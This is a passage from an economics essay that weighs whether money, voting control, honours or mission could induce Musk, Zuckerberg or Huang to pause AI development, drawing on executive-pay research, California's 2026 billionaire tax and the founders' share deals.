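Recognition could make a pause cheaper, because a founder might value shareholders' public approval of a modest award more than the money. The same concern for recognition could also make a badly designed contract backfire. Directors told the researchers that cutting a chief executive's pay signals to him that the board thinks less of him, and one said it amounted to firing him. Only 23% had ever made a significant cut, and their most common reasons were outside pressure, financial trouble or a request from the executive, none of which is a judgement on his performance.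 A founder who lost pay because he paused AI might see the loss as a judgement on his work, and he would probably accept it more easily if a government had ordered the pause.

These are the beliefs of directors and investors about chief executives. The researchers did not ask any chief executives, including founders or billionaires, what motivates them. The median chief executive of the 100 largest London-listed companies earned £3.6 million in 2021, compared with $14.4 million in the S&P 500. The survey also took place during the pandemic, when many boards were cutting pay. Edmans and colleagues expect most of their findings to hold in other countries, but applying them to someone with $150 billion is less certain. Extra spending money should matter even less to a founder, which strengthens the ranking in the table. It is still unclear how much a founder cares about thanks from a board he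 may control.

### What wealth does to behaviour

Few studies look at how richer executives behave, mainly because few countries record personal wealth. Sweden did, and Bo Becker used its data in a 2006 study of Swedish chief executives. He found that those with more wealth outside their companies had stronger incentives in their pay. The most likely explanation is that wealthier executives can bear more risk. A manager with little money of his own will want a high salary to make up for incentive pay that could fall to nothing, so giving him incentives costs the board more.

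That finding describes the contracts boards offer and does not show that rich executives respond to them more. Wealth probably makes someone readier to accept risky pay but less interested in any given amount of it. The effect of risk may also be small. Edmans and colleagues describe the relationship in Becker's data as weak, and directors in their survey rated an executive's appetite for risk as the least important influence on the mix of fixed and variable pay.

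In a 2018 paper, Oriana Bandiera, Renata Lemos, Andrea Prat and Raffaella Sadun recorded one working week for each of 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing companies in six countries. Chief executives from the owning family worked 9% fewer hours than professional managers, or four and a half hours less in a 50-hour week. Companies did better where chief executives worked longer, and the difference in hours accounted for about 18% of the gap in performance between the two groups.

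To find out why, an earlier version of the study looked at how 356 chief executives in India responded to bad weather and popular sporting events, which make a day at the office less attractive for everyone. The family members' responses suggested that they valued leisure more, or could more easily afford to take it.

This is the best evidence that wealth and security reduce effort, but the reduction is small. It is also harder to apply to Musk, Zuckerberg or Huang. Many family chief executives have the job because of who their parents are, while a founder who still runs his company after earning $100 billion has stayed even though he could retire. Founders' hours are probably not the problem anyway, because a pause depends on what a founder decides to build, and he could work 80 hours a week with or without one.

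In 2017, Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend tested whether options affect executives' decisions, rather than their hours. Boards give more options when they expect something to change, so a simple comparison can't show whether the options caused the change. Shue and Townsend therefore studied companies that set option grants several years ahead. When one plan ended and the next began, the grant often jumped on a date the company had fixed long before, for reasons unrelated to its prospects that year. A 10% increase in new options made the company's share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile. Most of the extra risk came from borrowing.

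So pay does change what chief executives decide, at least for hired managers of large American companies. Options reward taking chances because they gain when the share price rises and can't fall below zero. Musk's Tesla award works the same way, since a tranche pays nothing below its milestone, and on this evidence it should make him bolder rather than more cautious. But options were a large part of those managers' wealth, whereas Huang's awards are a tiny fraction of his. Also, few executives feel deeply about how much their company borrows, so an executive may borrow more for an extra few million dollars and still refuse to abandon a project he loves.

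### California's billionaire tax

California billionaires' responses to Proposition 40 are unusually good evidence of how much they mind losing money. The 2026 ballot measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion. *As billionaires fight a tax hike* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the tax would have applied to billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, so those who wanted to avoid it had to leave before the campaign had really begun.

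Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, left California ahead of a proposed wealth tax. Fox Business' *Billionaires make strategic moves out of California ahead of proposed wealth tax* describes state filings from December 2025 that moved several of his business entities, including his family office, out of the state. He spent $173 million on property in Miami and could have avoided nearly $15 billion in tax, according to *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California* (Lake, 2026). Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, also moved business entities out of the state, and former Uber CEO Travis Kalanick changed his address to Austin, Texas. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, had left as well. Musk had moved to Texas in 2020, so the tax would not have affected him.

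Page's choice fits the logarithm fairly well. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The tax escape map* put his fortune at $295 billion. For the saver with $100,000, the equivalent would be spending $59 to avoid the risk of a $5,000 bill. In December it wasn't certain that the proposal would reach the ballot, but with a one-in-three chance of the bill, the expected amount would still have been about $1,700. Most people would pay $59 to avoid that, and Page also got houses in Miami for his money.

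Burleigh listed Zuckerberg among the people who had already left California, but two days later Sinkewicz (2026), in *Meta agrees to let Mark Zuckerberg remain in California*, reported that he had negotiated a deal to stay. According to Meta, he had threatened to leave over the tax (CBS News, *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says*). He agreed to remain for eight years, and the board approved a plan to create new non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax. At the March value of his fortune, the tax would have been about $9 billion.

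The deal shows that a founder on a $1 salary will negotiate hard with his own company when enough money is at stake. But if Zuckerberg still lived in California on 1 January, leaving in the autumn would not have cancelled the bill, and his threat makes more sense as bargaining over how to pay it. Selling non-voting shares would have let him pay without giving up votes. So his response is mixed evidence, and some of his apparent concern about money may be concern about control.

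Huang stayed in California and said he was content to pay. He told an interviewer that being able to afford $8 billion in taxes over five years was "a privilege", and that he had not thought about the tax "even once". Fore (2026), in *As Jensen Huang watches his $136 billion wealth tumble*, quotes him as saying at an event in May that he preferred lower taxes but did not mind paying them. He risked nothing by saying these things, since the date for leaving had passed, and they made him popular. The better evidence is that he was still in California on 1 January, by which time Page had left. Huang explained that Nvidia's office is in Santa Clara because the skilled people are there.

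Voters rejected the tax on 3 November by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to the count reported six days later in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by more than ten to one.

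The $378 million they spent was a good investment in purely financial terms. The union behind the proposal expected it to raise $100 billion, so the campaign would have paid for itself for the billionaires if it made defeat even 0.4 percentage points more likely. Brin was among the large donors although he had taken steps to leave the state. He may have feared that the state would dispute his departure. He may also have opposed the tax on principle, in which case his donation is weak evidence that he was trying to reduce his own tax bill.

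### From a change of address to a change of plan

The response to the tax disproves the strongest sceptical claim, that money no longer affects the decisions of people this rich. Page had about $295 billion and rearranged his life to protect 5% of it. If γ were 2 for him, he would have had no reason to do so.

People may respond more strongly to a tax than to an equally large bonus, though. In experiments Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, students choosing between modest sums gave losses a little over twice the weight of equal gains. That ratio may not hold for billionaires, but they probably also weigh losses more heavily than gains. A founder who would move house to avoid losing $9 billion might make no major change to gain the same amount.

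More importantly, moving house was easy, and nobody in this group had to give up work he cared about to avoid the tax. Page had already stopped running Google, Thiel and Kalanick could invest or start companies from anywhere, and Zuckerberg could presumably have kept running Meta from another state. Huang came closest to a real conflict because he thought California was the right place for Nvidia, and he chose California. Of the three AI founders, he was the least troubled by the tax, although most of his wealth is in a single company, as Zuckerberg's is.

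Another episode that month points the same way. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, the company announced, after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. By 16 November his fortune was down to about $136 billion, more than $50 billion below its peak. Someone interested only in comfort could have retired on that. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and in Nvidia's statement he said he couldn't wait to get back to work. His annual pay, about 0.03% of his wealth, can hardly have drawn him back, but his shares could have, because every 1% his return added to Nvidia's share price was worth over $1 billion to him.

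A founder whose board offered pay for pausing would face a harder choice than any of these. Page kept his money by changing his residence, but Zuckerberg would have to give up the project on which Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion in a single year. A 5% gain in his wealth, matching the rate of the tax Page moved to avoid, would be about $9 billion. If the pause took 10% off Meta's value, that would cover only about half of his loss and leave nothing to compensate him for giving up the work.

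## Testing whether control matters more to the founder than money

A founder might turn down money for pausing AI because he cares more about keeping control of the company than about getting richer. Musk has said roughly this about Tesla for years, and Zuckerberg's share structure suggests he agrees. Neither fact shows how much money either man would give up for control.

### The costly-choice test

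In April 2022, after offering to buy Twitter, Musk told a conference that he didn't care about the economics of the deal at all. By July, technology shares had fallen and he was trying to withdraw. He blamed the number of fake accounts, but $44 billion had also become a very high price. Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase in October.

His remark in April cost him nothing, whereas going through with the deal cost billions. A costly choice, in which a founder gives up one thing to keep another, is better evidence of what he wants than anything he says. But he may also expect control to make him richer, for instance because he thinks he runs the company better than anyone else would. The test has to subtract that:

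> Price paid for control = money given up − extra profit the founder expected control to bring

If the estimate of how much money he gave up to keep control is clearly above zero, he values control for its own sake. The estimate should use what he knew at the time, since refusing an offer can look brilliant or foolish later. It also matters whether he or other shareholders bore the cost, and whether he could reverse the decision.

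Musk's purchase of Twitter counts against the idea that he would never give up votes at Tesla. He sold about $23 billion of Tesla shares in 2022, largely to pay for Twitter. He gave up about 3% of Tesla's votes through those sales and gained complete control of Twitter.

### Musk's demand for a quarter of Tesla's votes

On 15 January 2024, Musk posted that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes. He wanted enough to be influential, but "not so much that I can't be overturned", and said that without that share he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He owned about 13% of the company at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

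A 25% holding doesn't win a vote by itself, but it makes defeat much less likely. If every share votes, opponents need half of all the votes, and they have to find them among the shares the founder does not hold:

> Share of the other votes needed to defeat him = 50% ÷ (100% − his share of the votes)

| Founder and company | His share of the votes | Share of the other votes needed to defeat him |
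|---|---|---|
| Huang at Nvidia | 3.6% | 52% |
| Musk at Tesla, January 2024 | 13% | 57% |
| Musk at Tesla, late 2026 | about 20% | 63% |
| Musk at Tesla, his stated aim | 25% | 67% |
| Musk at Tesla, whole 2025 award | about 29% | 70% |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | over 61% | impossible |
| Musk at SpaceX | over 80% | impossible |

Tesla seems to have sized the 2025 award with Musk's demand in mind. *Control of Tesla Is at Stake in Vote on Elon Musk's Pay* (Ewing, 2025) reported that the 29% would fall to around 25% after taxes, and that at that level measures Musk opposed would be very difficult to pass.

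Musk's explanation has stayed fairly consistent. On an earnings call in July 2025, he said he feared that activist shareholders could easily oust him, but also that the board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy". In October, he said that he would not spend the money and wanted strong influence over Tesla's "robot army". He also worried that a bad recommendation from ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms whose voting advice many index funds follow, could lead to his removal.

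Denholm, Tesla's chair, told the Financial Times that voting rights were important to Musk and "money is not", in an interview reprinted in Tesla's *Schedule 14A* (2025). A month later she told CNBC that the award was "less about compensation and more about the voting influence". According to the transcript that Tesla filed, she said the board would have given him the votes without the pay if it could, but a company can create shares with extra votes only before it goes public. The award does give Musk the votes before the pay, since he can vote the shares in a tranche as soon as he earns it, long before they vest.

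Denholm was campaigning for the award when she said this. But Musk had written in January 2024 that he would accept a dual-class structure, which would have given him more votes and no more money. That is better evidence that he wanted votes, although he knew by then that he was unlikely to get such a structure.

Musk's threat to build AI outside Tesla is weaker evidence, because both money and control gave him reason to do it. He had already founded xAI in 2023 and owned a much larger share of it than of Tesla, so even if he cared only about money, he would have preferred to put his best AI projects there. Today he gains about $45 when SpaceX, which now owns xAI, adds $100 of value, and about $20 when Tesla does. Governance experts told BusinessLIVE (2024) that the threat could conflict with his duties as Tesla's chief executive, so carrying it out might have exposed him to lawsuits.

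In the same exchange, someone suggested that Musk's shares should be motivation enough. MotorBiscuit reported that he replied that the fund manager Fidelity held a similar stake and asked why it did not "show up for work". His argument is about being paid for labour, not control.

The 2018 award, which he demanded that Tesla honour in full, gave him votes as well as money. Exercising its options accounts for most of his rise from 13% of Tesla to about a fifth. He owed about $7.1 billion for the shares and could have paid in cash, but according to Electrek he let Tesla keep 17.5 million of them to cover the bill. Paying cash would have given him shares worth as much as he paid, along with another 0.5% of Tesla's votes. He would have had to borrow or sell something to raise the money, and he evidently thought the extra votes were not worth the trouble.

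### SpaceX gave him the votes first

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two awards the board made to Musk in early 2026, before the company sold shares to the public in June. The first, in January, was for 1 billion restricted Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. They vest in 15 tranches as SpaceX's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only once a permanent colony on Mars has at least a million inhabitants. The second, in March, was for about 302 million more, which require market values from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion and data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The world's power stations together produce about 3.5 terawatts on average.

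Musk can already vote all of these shares. If nobody ever settles Mars, he will never be able to sell the first billion, but he can keep voting them for as long as the award lasts. Elson, whose brief McCormick had drawn on in the Tesla case, told Kirkham that the package was a distraction from "the real story, which is complete control". Matthew Bloomfield, an accounting professor at the Wharton School, called the package "just a marketing document" for the share sale.

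The March award is a better test than the January one because Musk gave something up to get it. It replaced an xAI award that SpaceX took over when it bought the company. Under the old terms, he earned ordinary Class A shares equal to 0.2% of SpaceX each time the valuation passed one of 12 milestones, and he did not have to build anything in space. He had already received about 25 million shares for the first milestone, worth roughly $2.1 billion at that valuation. SpaceX cancelled those shares along with the rest of the award.

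The new award covers the same number of shares, but they carry ten votes each and he can cast those votes immediately. In return, he accepted a condition he may never meet. On the old terms, the 12 tranches would have been worth about $158 billion if SpaceX had reached a valuation of $6.565 trillion. So on paper he gave up $2.1 billion that he had already earned, and a good chance of much more, for about 3 billion votes.

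That is the clearest exchange of money for control in Musk's record, but he may have given up less money, and gained less control, than it appears. Class B shareholders elect most of SpaceX's directors, and Musk holds most of the Class B votes, so he could later ask a friendly board to relax the condition about data centres. Cancelling the earned shares may have spared him a large income tax bill. He also already had a large holding in SpaceX, so it isn't clear what the extra votes added beyond protecting his majority as the company issues more shares.

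The awards are also hard to reconcile with what he said about Tesla. He is chief executive and chairman of SpaceX, and the other shareholders combined cannot outvote him. He had told Tesla's investors that he should not have that much control over their company.

### The price of control in the merger talks

A merger of Tesla and SpaceX would have given Musk control of Tesla without requiring him to meet any milestones. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla, he would own about 37% of the combined company and cast 56% of the votes, because his SpaceX shares would keep their extra votes. He told investors in October 2026 that merging was "a good idea". Each board appointed a special committee to negotiate, and Musk, who had a conflict of interest, took no part.

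In filings dated 7 December, both companies announced that the talks had ended without agreement on price. Tesla's shareholders were likely to want about 20% more than the market price, according to Landymore (2026), in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*. Just before the talks ended, Tesla was worth about $1.62 trillion and SpaceX about $1.79 trillion. If SpaceX had paid the 20% premium in its own shares, Tesla's shareholders would have owned about 52% of a combined company worth $3.41 trillion. That stake would have been worth about $155 billion more than their Tesla shares, at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX and a fifth of Tesla, so he would have lost about $70 billion on his SpaceX shares and gained about $31 billion on his Tesla shares, a net loss of about $39 billion.

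The committees, not Musk, decided whether to accept that price. If he had been free to accept it and refused, that would be good evidence that he values control of Tesla at less than about $39 billion. He could perhaps have pressed SpaceX's directors to pay more, although its other shareholders would probably have sued. Tesla's approval was even harder to get, because the deal needed a majority of all Tesla's shares, so unvoted shares would count against it. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, warned that the announcement might be a negotiating step, so a later deal could still show what he is willing to pay.

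### OpenAI in 2017

Musk's dispute with OpenAI, the AI lab he co-founded as a non-profit in 2015, is often described as a fight over control. In 2017 the founders agreed they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the post of chief executive. Another founder, Ilya Sutskever, told him the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over a future general AI. Musk wrote in his own emails that his initial control would fade quickly as the board grew. The others refused his terms, and he left the board in February 2018.

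Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case went to trial in 2026. The case record weakens the idea that he wanted only control. According to notes of the 2017 talks that OpenAI quoted in January 2026, Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and deserved most of the shares. He also said he needed full control because he had suffered from lacking it before. People negotiating against him took those notes, and OpenAI chose which parts to quote. Still, they describe him asking for money and control together, so his demand doesn't show which he would have put first.

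By his own estimate, Musk also gave up little by leaving OpenAI. He wrote early in 2018 that only a merger with Tesla gave OpenAI any hope of matching Google, and that December he wrote that its chance of mattering without drastic change was zero.

Musk later had a clearer choice between control and money. In text messages from 2022 that came out in the litigation, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reminded Musk that OpenAI had offered him shares when it created its for-profit arm in 2019, and said the offer was still open. Musk had complained that the non-profit he funded was by then worth $20 billion. The shares would have brought him money but very little influence, and he did not take them. That fits a preference for control, but it also fits his stated objection that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and a wish to avoid weakening that complaint by profiting from OpenAI.

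### Zuckerberg's refusal and his voting shares

In 2006 Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook, as Meta was then called. Zuckerberg was 22 and owned about a quarter of it. Peter Thiel, a board member, has recounted that he and another director leaned towards selling and reminded Zuckerberg that he would receive $250 million. Zuckerberg replied that he would only use the money to start another social network, and he liked the one he already had.

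The refusal turned out to be very profitable. In October 2007 Microsoft bought a small stake at a price that valued Facebook at $15 billion. Zuckerberg did not know that in 2006, so whether money alone can explain his choice depends on how likely he thought such success was. Suppose Facebook would either reach $15 billion or end up selling for $100 million. If he cared only about the expected dollar value, a 6% chance of reaching $15 billion would have justified refusing.

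But the first $250 million would have changed his life far more than the next few billion. If his satisfaction rose with the logarithm of wealth, and he had $1 million besides his shares, he would have needed about a 46% chance of success. If failure would have left Facebook worthless, he would have needed a 67% chance. Few investors would have thought a two-year-old website that likely to succeed. Either Zuckerberg was extraordinarily confident, or he put a high value on keeping the company.

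He has protected his control of it ever since. His Class B shares carry ten votes each, but they become ordinary shares with one vote when he sells them, so he loses votes if he sells them to raise money. In December 2015, he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lifetimes. The following April, Facebook proposed a way for him to do this without losing control. Every shareholder would receive two new non-voting shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then have sold or given away two-thirds of his holding without losing any votes.

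Shareholders approved the plan with the help of Zuckerberg's majority of the votes, and other investors sued. Facebook withdrew it in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. He explained that the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for 20 years or more.

The plan is clearer evidence that he wanted control than of how much he would give up for it. It would have required no sacrifice from him, while other shareholders would have lost the prospect of his control fading as he gave shares away. He also gave up little by withdrawing it, if his explanation was right. But the plan suggests that he wanted the votes for some reason other than protecting his fortune, since he intended to give the fortune away. The main qualification is that the recipient, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, is a company that he and his wife control, so he would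 have kept a say over the money too.

His majority is now very secure. Based on Meta's 2026 proxy statement, he could sell about a third of his shares, worth roughly $60 billion, before his votes fell below half. He therefore wasn't in danger of losing control of Meta during the autumn's bargaining over California's billionaire tax. The non-voting shares that Meta's board approved for the tax bill resembled the 2016 plan, but selling $9 billion of his existing shares would have reduced his votes only from about 61% to 60%. He may have been guarding votes he will need later, as he gives more shares away.

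In a proposal listed by PRI, shareholders who want one vote per share at Meta write that 88% of outside shareholders supported the idea in 2025. Zuckerberg's own votes were enough to defeat it. If investors would pay 5% more for Meta's shares under equal voting, he gives up about $9 billion by refusing. Nobody knows the actual percentage, and it could be zero if investors think he runs Meta better when they can't overrule him. The same shareholders blame alarm over AI spending for a $214 billion fall in Meta's value in October 2025. Zuckerberg's share of that loss was about $28 billion, and Meta went on to plan even more spending for 2026. He may expect the spending to pay off, but no outside shareholder could make him reconsider.

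### Huang leads without special votes

Nvidia has one class of shares with one vote each, so Huang's share of the votes is as small as his stake. He has run the company since 1993 without voting control, and he has regularly sold shares even though his holding was already too small to protect him.

Huang may still care about being in charge. Former employees of AMD, a rival chipmaker, have said that AMD discussed merging with Nvidia in the mid-2000s, and that the talks failed because Huang insisted on running the combined company. AMD bought another graphics company, ATI, instead. The terms discussed with Nvidia never became public, so we don't know what Huang gave up, and he could reasonably have believed that his leadership would make the shares worth more. If the account is accurate, he cared about holding the top job, which he can keep only with his board's support.

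Huang's resignation and reinstatement in November 2026 are consistent with this, because he needed the directors, not his own votes, to put him back. He has kept their support through results, and a founder who depends on directors has to worry about results in a way that Zuckerberg does not.

### Control also protects wealth

All of these cases are hard to interpret because a founder who cares only about money also has good reasons to want control. Suppose Musk believes that Tesla would lose half its value without him. If shareholders ousted him when the company was worth $1.6 trillion, his one-fifth stake would lose $160 billion. Extra votes that made this 5 percentage points less likely would be worth $8 billion to him, even if he cared nothing for power. Denholm would not estimate what Tesla would be worth without Musk, but she said that his leadership added a premium to its price.

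Financial gains from control are usually modest in the United States, however. In a 2004 paper, Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales studied 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries. To estimate what control was worth, they measured how much more buyers paid for those blocks than for ordinary shares. The average premium was 14% of the value of the company's equity, but only about 1% in the United States, where courts and disclosure rules make it harder for a controlling owner to enrich himself. The buyers were mostly companies and investors, so the premium doesn't measure a founder's attachment to the company he built.

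Given this objection, Musk's demand for 25% of Tesla is not good evidence that he values control more than money. The stake would have protected his wealth, and his alternative was a company in which he owned more. His 2017 demands at OpenAI have a similar problem, because he asked for the money as well. The merger talks don't count either, because they were not his decision. SpaceX's exchange of his xAI award counts in part. The $2.1 billion loss was real, but he had a majority of the votes on whichever board might later restore the money.

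Zuckerberg's refusal to sell to Yahoo is the strongest evidence. He turned down a fortune when he had almost nothing else, and Facebook's odds of success would have had to be very high to justify that on financial grounds. But he might have refused out of attachment to the project as much as a wish to be in charge, and the refusal can't separate those motives, because selling would have meant giving up both the project and control. The 2016 plan separates them better, because he could have kept working on Facebook without a majority of its votes, yet he went to some trouble to keep that majority.

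The risk a pause poses to the founder's control differs greatly among the three companies. Zuckerberg would keep his voting majority, so a wish for control gives him no reason to refuse a pause. Huang could lose his job over one. Musk's risk at Tesla falls between theirs, because a pause would delay the milestones that bring him more votes, but he would keep the fifth of the votes he already has.

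## Testing for status and mission as motives

Zuckerberg may have refused Yahoo's money in 2006 because he wanted to stay in charge of Facebook, but mission or status would explain the refusal just as well. He may have cared about what Facebook could do in the world (mission), or he may have wanted to be known as the person who built it (status). A founder with either motive might turn down a large payment for pausing AI and still pause for the sake of his cause or reputation.

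Status is hard to study because successful executives receive honours, so if honoured chief executives run better companies, the success may have come first. Researchers therefore look for honours that a government created or ended for reasons unrelated to any one company.

### Executives who wanted a knighthood

New Zealand stopped awarding knighthoods and damehoods in April 2000, and a new government restored them in March 2009. Foreign chief executives of New Zealand companies were never eligible, so the change affected only local ones. *Knighthoods, damehoods, and CEO behaviour* (Raff and Siming, 2019) compares the two groups. After the abolition, companies with local chief executives cut employment by 21% relative to those with foreign ones, and their profit margins and productivity rose, according to *sacrifice corporate profits* (2016), an article from NHH, Raff's business school in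 Norway. When the titles came back, profits at the same companies fell and their chief executives became less willing to cut jobs. Bianchi, in *The Weird Effects of Knightood*, adds that the effects were strongest in industries with little competition.

Raff and Siming conclude that local chief executives had been keeping more staff than their companies needed because they hoped to receive a title that governments give for service to the country. Still, 21% is a surprisingly large effect for an honour that few of them would receive. New Zealand has few big companies, and those with foreign chief executives may have differed in other ways. The return of the titles also coincided with a worldwide recession, which could have affected the two groups differently.

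Germany offers a second test, with smaller and more believable effects. Between 1997 and 2008, six German states introduced orders of merit, medals for service to the state. Siming (2016), in *Government Awards as Economic Instruments of Governance*, found that companies in those states then employed 3.5% more people than otherwise expected. Their operating margins fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the evidence for lower profits is statistically weak. Companies whose chief executives went on to win a medal had about 7% more employees than the others and were no less profitable.

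Honours can also replace pay. Siming's *Orders of Merit and CEO Compensation* reports that nearly every Swedish chief executive used to receive one, and that their pay rose when Sweden ended the practice in the 1970s.

### Executives who work for less at admired companies

Working for an admired company seems to have a similar effect on pay. Every year, *Fortune* asks about 15,000 executives, directors and analysts which American companies they most admire. *The Impact of Firm Prestige on Executive Compensation* (Focke, Maug and Niessen-Ruenzi, 2016) found that between 1992 and 2010, chief executives of the top 100 companies earned about 8% less than comparable executives elsewhere, a difference of roughly $470,000 a year at the sample's average pay. The discount was larger where people in the company's home state cared more about status, which suggests that executives accepted lower pay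 partly in exchange for prestige. But executives who had led an admired company were also more likely to win seats on other boards, which helped their careers.

An admired company can pay its chief executive less, but personal fame has nearly the opposite effect because it lets a chief executive demand more. *Superstar CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2009) compared chief executives who won prestigious awards from the business press with similar executives who did not. After the awards, the winners' companies performed worse than they had before and worse than the other group's companies, while the winners' pay rose.

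Siming found no such decline after a German medal. He suggests this may be because a government can revoke a medal if the holder disgraces it, while a magazine cover is permanent. If he is right, an honour for pausing would work better if the founder could lose it by resuming early.

### How far this applies to founders in a race

The executives in these studies mostly spent other people's money. A hired manager who owns 0.5% of a company and keeps $10 million of unnecessary staff bears only $50,000 of the cost, and may accept that for a chance at a knighthood. If a pause cut Meta's value by 10%, Zuckerberg would lose about $19 billion. Huang would bear a smaller fraction of any loss at Nvidia, about 3.3%, but a 10% fall would still cost him billions of dollars.

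Another difference is that the founders don't need anyone to make them famous. Kang and colleagues (2017) found in *The Relationship Between CEO Media Appearances and Compensation* that chief executives' media appearances generally went with higher pay, but not for founders or executives who owned a lot of their company's shares. Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang would also gain little from the better job offers that partly explain the 8% pay discount at admired companies.

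Predictions from research on narcissism fit the three founders badly. In *Do narcissistic CEOs rock the boat?*, Aabo, Hoejland and Pedersen (2021) studied 457 chief executives of 281 companies. They used the idea of "narcissistic supply", the admiration that a person with an inflated view of himself needs from others. Large companies and high pay provide plenty of it. In jobs that provided little, strongly narcissistic chief executives took 6% to 8% more risk than slightly narcissistic ones. In jobs that provided a lot, they took 11% to 27% less, because they had a position to protect. The three founders' jobs provide about as much admiration as business can offer, so this research gives no reason to expect them to take extra risks, however narcissistic they are.

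Yet Zuckerberg is taking very large risks on AI. One explanation is that standing in a race depends on rank, so even a very famous person can lose it. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, which disappointed many developers. Within three months, Meta had agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Zuckerberg had put Scale AI's founder in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Zuckerberg also had good commercial reasons to catch up, so the episode is only weak evidence of a status motive.

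### Musk and the price of Mars

The evidence on mission is much better for Musk than for the other two, because he and several people close to him testified about it under oath. McCormick drew on their testimony in finding that he sincerely wants to settle Mars, partly as a refuge from dangerous AI, and thinks Tesla is worth his time only if it brings in money for that. Musk agreed in court that he had told two Tesla directors, Denholm and Ehrenpreis, that the benefit of working hard to earn the 2018 award was money to get humanity to Mars. Denholm recalled that he wanted whatever he spent his time on to help him raise capital for this, and Tesla's former general counsel also said that he wanted the award for Mars.

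That account helped the defendants because it explained why someone with such a large stake in Tesla would need more. McCormick accepted it even though she ruled against them.

An expensive mission changes how quickly extra money loses value to a founder. Suppose each dollar brings a Mars settlement closer by the same amount until the settlement is fully funded. For money spent on the settlement, γ is then zero, so the next billion dollars is worth as much to Musk when he has $500 billion as when he has $5 billion. Once he can fund all of it, another billion is worth no more to him than to any other billionaire. Whether pay can still motivate him therefore depends on how much the settlement costs.

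Musk has often said that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need about a million tons of cargo. In September 2024, he wrote that landing a ton of useful cargo there cost about $1 billion and that the price had to fall to $100,000. At the prices just before merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla ended, his shares in the two companies were worth about $1.1 trillion.

| Cost of landing one ton | Cost of a million tons | Share of the bill that $1.1 trillion would cover |
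|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (his target) | $100 billion | all of it, 11 times over |
| $1 million | $1 trillion | all of it, with little to spare |
| $10 million | $10 trillion | 11% |

If Musk reaches his target cost for landing cargo on Mars, he already has far more money than he needs, and the Mars argument for further pay fails. It also fails if a Mars city costs $80 billion, the figure he reportedly gave in 2017 during talks at OpenAI. But if landing a ton costs $10 million, almost any award would be useful to him. Money may matter to him even at the lower costs, because he could not in practice raise anything like $1.1 trillion. Selling that many shares would push down their price and reduce his voting power.

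Musk's spending gives mixed evidence that mission motivates him. He put about $100 million into SpaceX after selling PayPal in 2002, more than half of what he had, and has said he gave the company about a one-in-ten chance of success. Few people interested only in money would have done that. But in 2022 he raised about $23 billion by selling Tesla shares, the most he has raised that way in any year, and most of it went to buying Twitter. In October 2025, he told Tesla's investors that he wasn't going to spend the money from his new pay award, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to spend it on Mars.

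If Musk's Mars mission is a real motive and he can't afford it, a board can influence him with money, but paying him to pause would be expensive. However rich he was, a $32 billion loss on his Tesla shares would mean $32 billion less for Mars, so an offer would have to cover the whole loss. It wouldn't have to add much for giving up the work itself if Tesla is mainly a way for him to raise money.

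Musk's fear of AI complicates this. A Mars settlement protects people from a dangerous AI only if the AI stays on Earth. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, reportedly pointed out to Musk in 2012 that the AI could follow people there. If Musk accepts that, a pause that made AI safer would achieve part of what he wants from Mars, and he should be willing to give up some money for it.

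### Zuckerberg's two missions

Zuckerberg has announced two missions and has backed one far more heavily than the other. He pledged to give away 99% of his Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, in a letter to his newborn daughter in December 2015. He and Priscilla Chan wrote that they wanted to advance human potential and promote equality. Their organisation has since concentrated on biology, aiming to help scientists cure, prevent or manage all disease by the end of the century.

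In July 2025, he published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI more capable than people that would help each person pursue their own goals. He said other companies want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide which of these happened. He also acknowledged new safety risks and said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

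By late 2025, the couple's organisation had spent about $4 billion on basic science in nine years. Meta might spend $135 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, and Zuckerberg's 13% share of that is about $17.5 billion. The two sums are not quite comparable, because he expects a return on Meta's spending but gets none from science grants. He is also only 42 and promised to give the shares away over his lifetime, so moving slowly does not break the pledge.

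A better test is how Zuckerberg responded when investors wanted him to spend less on virtual reality. Meta's share price had collapsed by October 2022, partly because of that spending, and he had lost about $100 billion in a little over a year. Altimeter Capital, a shareholder, publicly asked him to limit the spending to $5 billion a year. He cut costs elsewhere, laying off about 21,000 people over the following months, but the virtual reality division lost $16 billion in 2023 and nearly $18 billion in 2024. His own share of the 2023 loss above Altimeter's limit was about $1.4 billion before tax.

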